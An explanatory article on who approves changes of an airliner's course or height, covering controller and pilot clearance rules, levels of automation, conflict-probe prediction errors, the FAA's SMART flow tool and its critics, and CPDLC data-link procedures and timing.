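# Human approval of software proposals in air traffic control and the cockpit, and the case for removing it

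## Who has to agree before an airliner changes course or height?

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving. In the airspace where airliners cruise, a crew normally may not change height or route without a controller's permission, and the controller cannot move the aircraft from the ground. The controller therefore authorises the change and a pilot carries it out, usually by setting an autopilot. For most of the service's history, people also had to notice that two aircraft would pass too close and work out what to do about it. Software now does part of that work. It predicts flight paths, warns of trouble minutes ahead and, in some control centres, proposes a solution. This raises the question of how many people still need to approve a change.

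Here, "approval chain" means the sequence of decisions between a proposed change and the aircraft carrying it out. Shortening the chain means removing one person's approval, or replacing it with a right of veto or with supervision after the fact.

Controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, called separation. For aircraft in cruise under radar control, this is typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) sideways or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, so two aircraft that would pass 3 miles apart at the same height are in conflict even though they would miss each other comfortably. In cruise, crews all set their altimeters to the same standard pressure and give their height as a flight level, in hundreds of feet, so flight level 350 is about 35,000 feet.

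### The people and the machines

The traffic manager, who balances demand and capacity across an airspace, has the first say. Traffic managers look at forecasts of how many flights will enter each block of airspace in the coming hours and where storms will close routes. They can hold a flight on the ground or send it on a longer route, but they do not keep individual aircraft apart.

That job belongs to the controllers of a sector, one block of airspace, who often work in pairs. The planning controller deals with flights that have not yet entered the sector and agrees with neighbouring sectors on where and at what height each one will enter. The tactical controller talks to the pilots and issues the instructions. Titles differ between countries, and in quiet hours one person may do both jobs. Both controllers have a display showing the position, height, speed and planned route of every flight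 nearby, and many also have a conflict probe, software that predicts flight paths and warns of conflicts minutes ahead. Controllers know only roughly how heavy an aircraft is, and they don't know what is happening in its cabin unless the crew tells them.

An airliner has two pilots. The pilot flying manages the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring normally works the radio and checks the other's actions. The captain may do either job, and the two can swap from flight to flight. They can see the fuel state, the engine readings, the aircraft's limits at its present weight and a radar picture of the weather ahead. They see other traffic only in part, through the window and on a display of nearby aircraft, and they do not have the other flights' plans.

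The flight management system is the onboard computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. It also calculates how high the aircraft can climb at its current weight. The autopilot holds or changes heading, height and speed according to the pilots' settings. In ordinary operation, neither system is used to detect conflicts with other aircraft. A separate device, TCAS, works independently of air traffic control. When a collision threatens, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate.

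*Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*, part of the American regulator FAA's manual for pilots, states that the duties of pilot and controller "intentionally overlap" so that each can cover for the other's failure. Their information overlaps much less. The controller sees the traffic, while the pilot knows about the aircraft's limits, the weather ahead and any emergency on board. Removing either person therefore removes knowledge as well as a second opinion, unless a data link supplies that knowledge.

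### What the rules let each of them do

A change of height or route needs a clearance. ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024), a set of standards from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines this as authorisation for an aircraft to proceed under conditions that an air traffic control unit specifies. "Unit" in that document means a collective body performing a service, so the wording of the definition does not require a human to originate the clearance. The companion procedures in ICAO's *Air Traffic Management* (2016), with amendments up to November 2024, leave less room for this because they give the duty of checking the pilot's reply to "the controller".

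Under those procedures, controllers issue clearances solely to separate and expedite traffic, and a clearance gives authority to proceed only with respect to known traffic. A clearance to climb does not mean that the aircraft is light enough to reach the new level or that the air there is smooth.

A crew must follow its clearance. The American rule, in the eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, allows a captain to deviate only after obtaining an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to a TCAS resolution advisory. A captain who deviates because of an emergency or an advisory must tell air traffic control as soon as possible. A pilot who is uncertain about a clearance must immediately ask for clarification.

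The written rules give pilots a weaker right to refuse a clearance than their everyday use of the word "unable" suggests. Under ICAO's rules, a captain who finds a clearance unsuitable may request a different one and will get it "if practicable". The FAA manual tells pilots to ask for an amendment whenever a clearance is unacceptable on safety grounds, while the American rule forbids flying against an air traffic control instruction except in an emergency. None of these texts includes a right simply to decline. A refusal gets its force chiefly from the standard that gives the captain final authority over the aircraft while in command. Under more specific provisions, a crew that cannot hold an assigned speed or rate of climb must say so, and the controller must then find another way to keep the aircraft apart. The procedures explicitly call for the crew's consent in one case, when a controller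 wants to slow a jet below 250 knots early in its descent.

Controllers can also refuse a crew's request. If traffic does not permit a new level, the controller answers "unable" and, where circumstances warrant, offers an alternative.

An ordinary change of course or height needs the agreement of both the controller and the cockpit, but in an emergency the captain can act without the controller's agreement. ICAO rules let the captain depart from them where safety makes it absolutely necessary. They also leave the captain responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including following a resolution advisory. The controller has no equivalent power to change the aircraft's course or height without the cockpit's agreement.

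### One climb, by voice

Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying north, both at flight level 350, and their paths cross. If nobody acts, they will lose separation. The controller decides to climb A to flight level 370 rather than 360, which would also provide the required 1,000 feet of separation, because eastbound flights usually use odd thousands of feet.

Each step below includes a point at which a person can stop the change.

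1. The planning controller notices the crossing while A is still in the previous sector, and could ask the controller there to send A in at 370. That controller may refuse because of other traffic. Suppose this happens, and the conflict passes to the tactical controller.

2. The tactical controller looks for other aircraft at and below 370 and settles on the climb. Turning B would be another answer. Until the controller transmits, nothing has changed, but the decision cannot wait indefinitely: ICAO requires controllers to issue clearances early enough for the aircraft to comply.

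3. The controller gives A's call sign and says "climb to flight level three seven zero". Both pilots should hear it. They check whether the aircraft can reach that level at its present weight and what the weather looks like up there. If the climb is beyond the aircraft they answer "unable", and the controller has to think again.

4. The pilot monitoring repeats the new level and the call sign. This is the read-back, and level instructions are among the items that ICAO says a crew must always read back. A pilot flying who heard a different number can object here.

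5. The controller listens and must immediately correct any mistake. If the read-back is right, the controller normally says nothing more. AVweb's *Hear Back, Read Back*, which a controller wrote, concedes that workload "often seduces us to move on" while the pilot is still talking. There is a second weakness here. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), by an American advisory body, includes perception driven by expectation in its list of controllers' vulnerabilities, and a controller who has just said 370 expects to hear 370.

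6. A pilot, commonly the pilot flying, sets 37,000 feet in the autopilot's altitude selector, and the other pilot checks the figure. A clearance that arrives as a text message needs no spoken read-back unless the local authority asks for one, but somebody in the cockpit still has to accept it.

7. The pilot flying starts the climb. The autopilot flies it and levels off at 370. Either pilot can disconnect the autopilot on the way up.

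8. The controller watches A's height change on the display. Once A is through 360 it has its 1,000 feet above B. If A climbs too slowly, the controller can turn one of the two aircraft; if that fails as well, TCAS is the last barrier, and its order goes to the pilots without passing through the controller.

People can intervene at every step, but not in the same way. If the controller does not speak, the crew does not accept, or nobody sets the selector, A stays where it is. At the read-back check, however, the climb goes ahead unless the controller objects, so even the all-human chain has a step where silence counts as consent.

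### Approval, veto and report

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale for this difference in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) prints a ten-level version that it credits to a later work by Sheridan. Here is that version applied to the controller's part in aircraft A's climb.

| Level | What the computer does | In the case of aircraft A |
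|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The controller devises the climb unaided |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every climb, descent and turn that would work |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows "A to 370"; the controller issues the clearance |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The controller presses "accept" and the clearance goes to A |
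| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The clearance goes after, say, 20 seconds unless the controller cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The clearance goes and the controller gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The controller can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own criteria call for it | The controller may or may not get a notice |
| 10 | Acts alone | The controller has no part in it |

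Strictly speaking, approval is level 5, where the computer acts only if a person says yes. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action, and at level 7 it acts and then tells the person. Below level 5 the computer carries nothing out, so the person's decision is still necessary. Levels 5 and 6 differ in practice when the controller is busy with another aircraft and does nothing. At level 5 aircraft A then stays at 350 and the conflict with B remains, while at level 6 aircraft A gets a clearance to climb, whether or not the climb was a good idea. Neither default is safe in itself, and which is worse depends on how often the software proposes something wrong compared with how often a controller would be late in approving something right.

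According to the 1997 report, the operator cannot influence the decision at level 7. In a control room, however, a controller could still send a second clearance to undo the first, though the aircraft may already be climbing by then. The 1998 report warns that the levels are qualitative, so a step from 5 to 6 need not be the same size as a step from 6 to 7.

Each link in the chain also needs its own rating on the scale. Software that sends clearances without asking the controller is at level 7 or above on the ground, but the crew of A may still have to accept the message before it takes effect.

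A single level of automation also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed grading automation on four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Radar processing has long automated much of the gathering, and a conflict probe automates part of the analysis. In the climb by voice, the controller chooses the action, and carrying it out is split between a person speaking, a person setting the selector and an autopilot. A control centre can therefore be highly automated in the first two functions and still be at level 1 in the third. Approval of a proposal comes between choosing an action and carrying it out.

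In 1998 the National Research Council said that how much software is allowed to choose should depend on how uncertain the consequences are. When software automatically hands a flight over from one controller to the next, the result is easy to predict and the risk is fairly low. When software sends a clearance to an aircraft, the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly, so the panel wanted tasks of that kind kept at the lower levels of automation. The argument is sensible, but part of it is about missing information. If the aircraft reliably reported what it could do, there would be less uncertainty about whether the pilot could comply, though the pilot could still make a mistake for as long as a person had to carry out the instruction.

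The National Research Council's earlier report distinguishes autonomy, the power to act without asking, from authority, the power to overrule. An autopilot in a climb has plenty of autonomy but little authority, because the pilots can disconnect it. The Airbus A320's protection against flying outside safe limits has full authority, because pilots can override it only by switching off certain flight control computers. On the Boeing 777, the corresponding limits are soft, so the crew can exceed them.

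People in aviation more often speak of being in, on or out of the loop. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), a NASA researcher's article for an air traffic safety magazine, defines these terms. A person in the loop has direct control, like a controller giving take-off and landing clearances at a busy airport. A person on the loop supervises automation and has to step in if it fails. A person out of the loop has no control, or gets no feedback on what the automation is doing. Pilots in cruise are mostly on the loop already, since the flight management system steers while a small display, the flight mode annunciator, shows which state the automation is in. Barshi regards being on the loop as the difficult position. His example is Korean Air Lines flight 007, which was probably lost in 1983 in part because the crew did not recognise that the Boeing 747 had remained in heading mode instead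 of switching to navigation mode.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not correspond neatly to approval and veto on Sheridan's scale. Barshi describes airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, as out of the loop when they rely on software that weighs wind, weight, traffic and connections in ways that are mostly opaque to them. A dispatcher who is out of the loop in this way may still have to sign the plan, which is approval at level 5 on the scale.

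## What does the software propose, and how does it work it out?

In aircraft A's climb, people noticed the crossing and chose how to resolve it. Three kinds of software now help with that work. A conflict probe warns a sector controller that two aircraft will pass too close. An arrival manager gives controllers a landing order and a time for each aircraft, sometimes with a speed or heading to meet that time. A flow tool proposes routes and departure times to traffic managers, hours or days ahead. Arrival managers and flow tools routinely make proposals, but conflict probes mostly just warn, so in ordinary en-route control the controller still works out how to resolve a conflict.

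### What a conflict probe does

The American probe began as the User Request Evaluation Tool, or URET, which the non-profit research organisation MITRE developed in the 1990s. The probe looks for conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead, and its functions are now part of ERAM, the system that processes radar and flight plan data in American en-route centres. NATS, which runs en-route control in Britain, introduced iFACTS, a comparable tool that looks about 18 minutes ahead, at its Swanwick centre in 2011. Control centres also have an older, separate alarm, which goes off when two aircraft are within a minute or two of losing separation.

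Both probes let controllers test a change before issuing it. A controller considering a climb to flight level 370 for A enters it as a trial, and the display shows whether the new path conflicts with any other aircraft. URET is named for this use, in which a pilot requests a new level and the controller checks whether it is free. In these trials the software checks the controller's proposal, whereas elsewhere the controller approves the software's.

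Prediction is a sensible part of the job to automate. According to the National Research Council's 1998 report, unaided controllers have difficulty picturing where several aircraft with changing speeds will be relative to one another, even five minutes ahead. Software can compare every pair of aircraft, or 190 pairs for twenty aircraft, and check them all again whenever new radar data arrive.

### How the software predicts a flight path

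The crudest method predicts an aircraft's path by extending a straight line from its present position, using its present velocity. This works for a minute or two. After that, the prediction is wrong because aircraft turn at waypoints, level off or start to descend.

A probe that looks 20 minutes ahead needs more information. It uses the route from the flight plan, the level the controller has cleared the aircraft to, a model of how that type of aircraft climbs and cruises, and a wind forecast. It then projects the aircraft's position forward along the route in small steps. At each step it works out the airspeed, adds the wind to get the ground speed, and updates the height from the expected rate of climb or descent. The result is a list of positions, heights and times.

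Wind can cause errors in an aircraft's predicted position. Radar measures ground speed directly in steady cruise, so these errors arise when the wind changes further along the route, or when the aircraft turns or climbs into different air. A 10-knot error in predicted ground speed puts the predicted position off by 1.7 nautical miles after ten minutes and 3.3 after twenty.

Weight matters most in a climb. Suppose the model predicts a climb of 1,000 feet a minute, but a heavily loaded aircraft climbs at only 700. After three minutes it is 900 feet lower than predicted, which is nearly the entire vertical minimum. Predictions are therefore worse for climbing and descending aircraft than for aircraft in level flight, and controllers often use a climb to resolve a conflict.

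The hardest error to model is unknown intent, and a better weather forecast would not fix it. The software has only the clearances that somebody has entered. If a controller tells a crew by voice to turn 20 degrees around a storm and does not enter the heading, the probe keeps predicting the old route. Five minutes later, an aircraft flying 8 miles a minute is about 14 miles from its predicted position.

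### Aircraft A and B in numbers

The crossing of A and B is simple enough to calculate by hand. On a map with distances in nautical miles east and north, A starts at the origin and flies east at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute. B starts at (64, −56), which is 64 miles east and 56 miles south of A, and flies north at 450 knots, or 7.5 miles a minute. Both are at flight level 350.

Only B's motion relative to A matters. B's relative position is r = (64, −56). Its relative velocity is B's velocity minus A's, so v = (0, 7.5) − (8, 0) = (−8, 7.5). After t minutes the relative position is r + vt, and the distance between the aircraft is smallest when

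t = −(r·v) / |v|²

Here r·v = 64 × (−8) + (−56) × 7.5 = −932, and |v|² = 64 + 56.25 = 120.25. The aircraft are closest after 932 / 120.25, or about 7.75 minutes. B is then 2.0 miles east and 2.1 miles north of A, so the miss distance is about 2.9 miles. B crosses A's track roughly half a minute before A gets there. The aircraft would not collide, but they would break the 5-mile minimum.

Relative to A, B moves in a straight line at a speed of |v|, about 10.97 miles a minute. By Pythagoras, B comes within 5 miles of A when it is √(5² − 2.9²), or about 4.1 miles, short of the closest point. It covers that distance in 0.37 minutes, so the aircraft lose separation 0.37 minutes before the closest point, at about 7.4 minutes, and regain it 0.37 minutes after, at about 8.1.

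A must be 1,000 feet above B before 7.4 minutes. At 1,000 feet a minute, it must start climbing by about 6.4 minutes. If the call, the read-back and setting the altitude selector take half a minute in total, the controller has to start speaking before 6 minutes. If A is heavy and climbs at only 500 feet a minute, the climb must begin by 5.4 minutes.

Other solutions require only small changes if they come early. At time zero, a right turn of 3 degrees would take A behind B with a miss distance of 5.3 miles. Five minutes later, the turn would have to be about 8 degrees to achieve the same result. Slowing A by 25 knots at the start would also be enough, with a miss distance of 5.2 miles. An unforecast headwind that slowed A by 25 knots would have the same effect without anyone acting, and the probe's warning would then have been false.

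### Missed alerts and false alerts

A designer has to decide how close a predicted pass must be before the probe warns the controller. If predictions were perfect, the threshold would be 5 miles. Because they aren't, some pairs of aircraft predicted to pass 6 miles apart will pass at 4, and some predicted to pass at 4 will pass at 6. A wider threshold catches more of the real conflicts but adds false alerts.

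The table shows the size of this trade-off, assuming for simplicity that the aircraft are all at the same level, every miss distance is equally common, and the prediction errors follow a bell curve. "Typical error" is the standard deviation of that curve. The figures are calculated from these assumptions and do not describe any particular probe.

| Typical error | Probe warns if the predicted miss distance is under | Real conflicts missed | Alerts that are false |
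|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 5 miles | 16% | 16% |
| 2 miles | 8 miles | 1% | 38% |
| 1 mile | 5 miles | 8% | 8% |
| 1 mile | 6 miles | 2% | 18% |

When the typical prediction error is 2 miles, the designer can nearly eliminate missed conflicts only by accepting that more than a third of the alerts are false. Halving the error cuts the share of false alerts by about half, with a similar rate of missed conflicts. Better prediction can therefore reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas moving the alert threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

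Waiting also improves the prediction, because there is less time left for errors to grow. If a probe gave no warning about A and B until minute 6, the warning would be much more reliable, but the climb at 1,000 feet a minute would then have to start almost at once.

These error rates are hard to measure in service. When a controller acts on an alert, the two aircraft stay apart, and their tracks no longer show whether they would have lost separation. An alert can also be correct but useless, as when the software predicts a conflict from the current clearances but the controller already plans to level off one of the aircraft. Testers therefore need recorded traffic or simulations, and they have to decide which alerts to count as false.

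The harm a false alert can do depends on what the software is allowed to do. If it only warns, the controller spends a few seconds checking the alert. If it could also send the clearance, it would move an aircraft for no reason, possibly towards other traffic. A second check by the same software would give limited protection, because it would use the same wind forecast and assumed weight.

### From a warning to a proposal

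The software searches for a solution by listing possible changes, predicting the path that would follow from each, discarding those that cause another conflict or exceed what the aircraft can do, and ranking the rest. For A, the list would include the climb to 370, a small turn behind B and a reduction in speed. The ranking is a matter of policy as much as mathematics, since somebody has to decide how much extra fuel to burn for a given amount of extra distance from B.

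In the 1990s NASA built a system that did this, the Center TRACON Automation System (CTAS). A TRACON is an American facility that controls traffic around airports. According to the National Research Council, the system's descent advisor used a predicted path for each aircraft, based on its type, its preferred manoeuvre and local atmospheric data. It checked for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. When it found one, it tried changes of speed and height, and offered a turn only if none of those worked. The proposal appeared on the fourth line of the aircraft's label on the controller's display, and could be as specific as "descend to flight-level 70".

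CTAS was chiefly an arrival manager, designed to use runways more fully, and resolving conflicts was a secondary task. Suppose three aircraft would reach a runway at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:05 if nobody intervened, and landings must be at least two minutes apart. An arrival manager schedules them for 12:00, 12:02 and 12:05, so the second aircraft must arrive one minute later. The software can let the controller decide how to delay it, or it can calculate the speed that will produce the delay.

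In CTAS, the scheduling part began this calculation about 200 miles, or 45 minutes, before the final approach. The descent advisor turned the schedule into speeds and a point to begin the descent, and added a detour if changing speed was not enough. Another tool, for controllers near the airport, proposed a runway and a place in the sequence. Its more active version also proposed speeds and headings.

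Frankfurt used a simpler arrival manager, COMPAS, daily from 1991. COMPAS put one of four letters beside each aircraft. X meant the controller should speed it up by up to two minutes, O meant no action, R meant a delay of up to four minutes, and H meant holding it for longer than that. The aircraft that must lose one minute would get an R, and the controller would choose the clearance to achieve that delay.

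The early results were encouraging about efficiency but provided little evidence about safety. According to the council's report, COMPAS reduced planning and coordination work. In live trials of the tool for controllers near the airport, traffic flow improved by 13 percent, and a six-month study at Dallas found no overall increase in communications. A 1994 estimate put the possible fuel saving from CTAS at 45 to 135 kg per landing. The council thought CTAS was too new to tell whether controllers would come to trust it too much. It saw a safeguard in the fact that controllers still had to speak each clearance aloud, because they would be more likely to think about it than if they sent it with a keystroke.

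### Do today's tools really propose nothing?

In January 2026, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute described controllers' current tools in much more modest terms. They wrote in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that the tools identify potential conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take", and that no existing system automates controllers' decisions.

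This claim is too broad to cover all air traffic control tools. Thirty-five years earlier, COMPAS already showed controllers which arrivals to speed up and which to delay. CTAS went further and proposed specific ways to resolve conflicts in field tests at Dallas–Fort Worth and Denver.

The claim holds up much better as a statement about resolving conflicts in cruise. URET, its successor in ERAM, and iFACTS detect conflicts and test the controller's own ideas. The scheduling part of CTAS later went into service across the United States, but the descent advisor's solutions to conflicts did not enter routine use. NATS also knows iFACTS directly, because its own controllers use it. The nearest thing to an exception that Carvell and colleagues name is ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that was not yet in operation.

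This limits what we can learn from today's control rooms. Controllers have decades of practice accepting and rejecting proposals from arrival managers, but those proposals are mostly about order and timing. Controllers have had far less practice judging proposals for resolving conflicts, where a poor choice can put two aircraft too close together instead of wasting minutes and fuel.

### SMART and the traffic managers

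The largest recent step in the United States was in planning. On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), a traffic flow tool. The Boston company Air Space Intelligence had won the contract in June. ExecutiveGov reports that the 12-year, $875 million contract also pays for Flow Management Data and Services, the new main software for the FAA's national Command Center. *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA press release announcing the award, describes SMART as an enhancement within that larger system.

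SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing. It uses them to forecast how many flights would use each part of the airspace and how many that part can handle. If a sector can handle 15 flights in a quarter of an hour and 19 are forecast, four need another time or route, and SMART recommends which. Davis explains in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not the generative kind that writes text.

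The FAA says in its publications that SMART identifies "potential conflicts", so it is easily confused with a conflict probe. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy encouraged this confusion. AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* quotes him as saying that a controller would get a notice and could adjust one aircraft's path an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict. Taken literally, that is hardly possible for a pair like A and B, because an aircraft that takes off one minute late is 8 miles behind its predicted position in cruise, more than the separation minimum. Software can usefully predict two hours ahead that a sector will be crowded, but not that two particular aircraft will pass 3 miles apart.

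The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* gives the more believable account. It describes a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for separation.

According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington examine SMART's output and forward recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center sends them to individual control facilities, where local management decides whether to use them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) says that accepted reroutes then go to the airlines, which can also decline them. At the airline, the flight's dispatcher would handle the change. If the aircraft is already flying, its crew still needs an amended clearance from a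 controller.

On Sheridan's scale this is level 4, where the computer suggests and people do everything else. SMART has so far added up to four points at which someone can reject a proposal before it reaches a controller and a pilot. This is defensible for a planning tool because there is time for four people to review a decision about a departure two hours away, though not one about aircraft A's climb.

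The extra approvals did not satisfy critics. In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, objects mainly that it was not involved in SMART's design, testing or implementation and therefore cannot speak to the software's effect on controllers. Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, said the FAA should not use his constituents "as guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system".

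Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, replied that this misdescribes the product. "The machine never makes a decision," he said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, stressing that its users are traffic managers, who can accept or reject its recommendations. He is right that SMART does not control aircraft, but that does not show that its recommendations are good or that busy people will examine them properly.

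More than two dozen lawmakers pursued those points in a letter of 9 October, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published. They asked the FAA to pause SMART, and to explain which AI models it uses and how the agency had validated their accuracy, including in severe weather and when data are missing. They also asked how much weight staff should give a recommendation, whether the FAA records each acceptance and override, and whether a controller or traffic management specialist can still override a recommendation after the local facility's leaders have accepted it. If they can't, the people closest to the traffic have lost a veto, even though the number of approvals has gone up.

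The FAA extended SMART to all 22 American en-route centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation. Davis reports that officials said testing and staff training had come first. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats complained in a letter about the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. They also cited the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, which CNA attributes to a telecommunications fault at the FAA.

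At a hearing on 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded it because aviation companies wanted to try it on more routes. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that he said the software was separate from controllers' systems and described a safety officer's role in the project. He named no benchmarks when asked which ones would show that SMART was ready to expand.

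The results so far come from the FAA and an airline that supports the project. By the FAA's count, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes by 10 November, and on average each one cut the flight by 10 minutes and its fuel use by almost 80 gallons. The savings add up to about 30 hours of flying and 14,000 gallons over seven weeks. That is fewer than four reroutes a day in a system that handles tens of thousands of flights. The total later passed 200. Some flights saved much more than the average. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* mentions one from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. These figures cover reroutes that people accepted, and the FAA has not said how it estimated the time and fuel the flights would otherwise have used.

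The only acceptance rate comes from Delta Air Lines, which told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 recommendations (86 percent) on 4 November, when there was bad weather to avoid. That rate could reflect good proposals or reviewers who approve nearly everything. To tell the two apart, the FAA would have to publish why staff turned down the other eight and how many of the 50 accepted turned out to be mistakes.

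## How does an approved clearance reach the autopilot?

A controller can send an approved climb or new route to the aircraft by voice or through controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), which replaces some spoken clearances with text messages in fixed formats. Crews have used CPDLC over the oceans since the 1990s because long-range radio is noisy and slow. The United States has a national programme called Data Comm. In Europe, most flights above flight level 285 must have CPDLC. *Datalink in Europe* (2025), published by OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and dispatchers, reported that Europe's flight-planning system would automatically reject plans above that level from 4 November 2025 unless they declared CPDLC correctly.

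CPDLC delivers the clearance to a screen in the cockpit. On most airliners it can also load a new route into the flight management system, but a pilot still has to activate that route and set any new altitude by hand.

### A climb by text message

Suppose the controller sends aircraft A's climb by CPDLC. The controller picks flight level 370 from a menu, and the ground system builds the message and sends it. A's crew logged on to the control centre earlier under their flight number, so the message appears only in A's cockpit. ICAO's *OESB* (2025), a safety bulletin on errors over the North Atlantic, advises both pilots to read each message silently and separately before comparing what they think it means. They check that the aircraft can reach 370, as they would for a spoken clearance, and send one of three replies:

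- WILCO means that they accept the clearance and will follow it.
- UNABLE means that they refuse it, so A stays at 350.
- STANDBY means that they need more time. They must still send WILCO or UNABLE afterwards.

On a typical Boeing 737, the message appears on the screen the pilots use to program the flight management system, with the replies labelled ACCEPT, REJECT and STANDBY. A pilot turns the altitude selector to 37,000 feet and presses a button for one of the autopilot's climb modes. On a typical Airbus A320, the message appears on a separate small display, where a pilot selects WILCO and then presses SEND. The pilot turns a similar altitude knob and pushes or pulls it to start the climb. On both types, the cleared altitude is already in the aircraft in computer-readable form, but a person copies it from one device to another.

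A WILCO reply gives the controller less information than a read-back because it doesn't repeat the number. A crew that misreads the text as 390 sends the same WILCO as a crew that reads it correctly. CPDLC makes the misunderstanding less likely but removes the check that would expose it, unless the pilots' setting is visible on the ground.

### A route change

Suppose A's route runs straight to waypoint R, and the controller wants A to go through P and Q first to avoid a storm. The controller sends the message CLEARED TO R VIA P Q. NAV CANADA (2026), the company that runs Canadian air traffic control, has circulated guidance from ICAO's data-link manual that the crew should read the message, load it, review the result and respond. The table shows how this typically works on the two types, though details vary with the equipment and the airline's procedures.

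| Step | Boeing 737 | Airbus A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Both pilots read the message on the flight management system's screen | Both pilots read it on the data-link display |
| Load | A pilot presses LOAD, and the new route appears as a proposed change | A pilot presses LOAD, and the new route goes into the secondary flight plan, a store for routes not in use |
| Compare | The map shows the proposed route as a dashed line beside the active one | The map can show the secondary plan beside the active one |
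| Activate | A pilot presses EXEC | A pilot makes the secondary plan the active one |
| Reply | A pilot selects ACCEPT | A pilot selects WILCO, then SEND |

The aircraft keeps following the old route until a pilot activates the new one. When a pilot loads the message, the flight management system checks that its format fits the navigation database. The crew have to check that the route is complete, that the waypoints are in the right order with no gaps, and that the weather and fuel allow it.

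ICAO's guidance is inconsistent about the order of the last two steps. One passage in its bulletin puts WILCO before activation, while another tells crews to execute the clearance and then reply. The manual extract from NAV CANADA gives a good reason for activating first: some crews sent WILCO and then forgot to activate the route, or found that they couldn't comply. The *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026), which L3Harris, the contractor for the American programme, writes for airlines, also tells pilots to execute the clearance before replying. Activating first delays the reply a little, but WILCO then confirms that the crew have executed the clearance, rather than that they intend to.

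In some aircraft, pilots can load most route messages, including an instruction to fly direct to a waypoint. According to NAV CANADA, most aircraft with the older system used over the oceans and in the United States can load routes, but only a few with the older European system can. In aircraft that can't, a pilot reads the waypoints from one screen and types them into another. Crews of the 737 and A320 also set heights, headings and assigned speeds by hand.

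The LOAD button does not always load everything in a message. L3Harris warns that some American messages change the arrival procedure, the published route towards the airport. These messages carry the words MANUALLY LOAD ARRIVAL. If only the arrival changes, the pilots may still see a LOAD prompt, but pressing it does not load the arrival.

### Is there time for a text message?

ICAO's required communication performance (RCP) specifications limit how long the whole exchange can take. According to OPSGROUP, RCP 240 and RCP 400 allow a controller at most 240 and 400 seconds, respectively, to issue an instruction and receive a response.

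According to ICAO's *Asia/Pacific Region Combined PBCS Monitoring Report* (2026), RCP 240 requires 95 percent of replies to arrive within 180 seconds of the message being sent, and 99.9 percent within 210 seconds. The network's share of those times is 120 and 150 seconds, which leaves the crew 60 seconds in each case. The FAA also calculates the crew's response time by subtracting the transmission time from the total.

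European control centres use a shorter limit. EUROCONTROL's *Recommended Practices for CPDLC in Europe* (2026) gives a ground timeout of 120 seconds and tells Airbus crews to check by voice before acting on any message more than two minutes old.

Aircraft A must start its climb by 6.4 minutes if it climbs at 1,000 feet a minute. The table below assumes the climb begins when the controller gets the answer. The last column allows another half minute for a spoken clearance in case no answer comes.

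| Method | Time allowed for the exchange | Latest time to start | Latest time that leaves room for a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.5 minutes | 5.9 minutes | – |
| CPDLC with the European timeout | 2 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| CPDLC under RCP 240 | 4 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| CPDLC under RCP 400 | 6.7 minutes | Too late at the outset | Too late at the outset |

The RCP rows are a harsh test because ICAO wrote those specifications mainly for remote airspace, while A and B are under radar control. Code7700, a reference site for pilots, quotes an ICAO manual that gives 30 nautical miles as an example of the spacing such a specification might support. With aircraft that far apart, a slow reply matters much less. Still, the European row shows that a controller using CPDLC for A has to decide about two minutes earlier than one using the radio, when the prediction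 is less reliable.

Most replies arrive well inside the limits. At Oakland, which controls much of the North Pacific, 99.4 percent of 416,414 exchanges in the second half of 2025 finished within 180 seconds. But only 99.6 percent finished within 210 seconds, short of the 99.9 percent target, so about one in 260 took longer. At Maastricht, which controls upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-west Germany, the average was already well below 30 seconds in the service's early years, about as quick as the radio call assumed for A.

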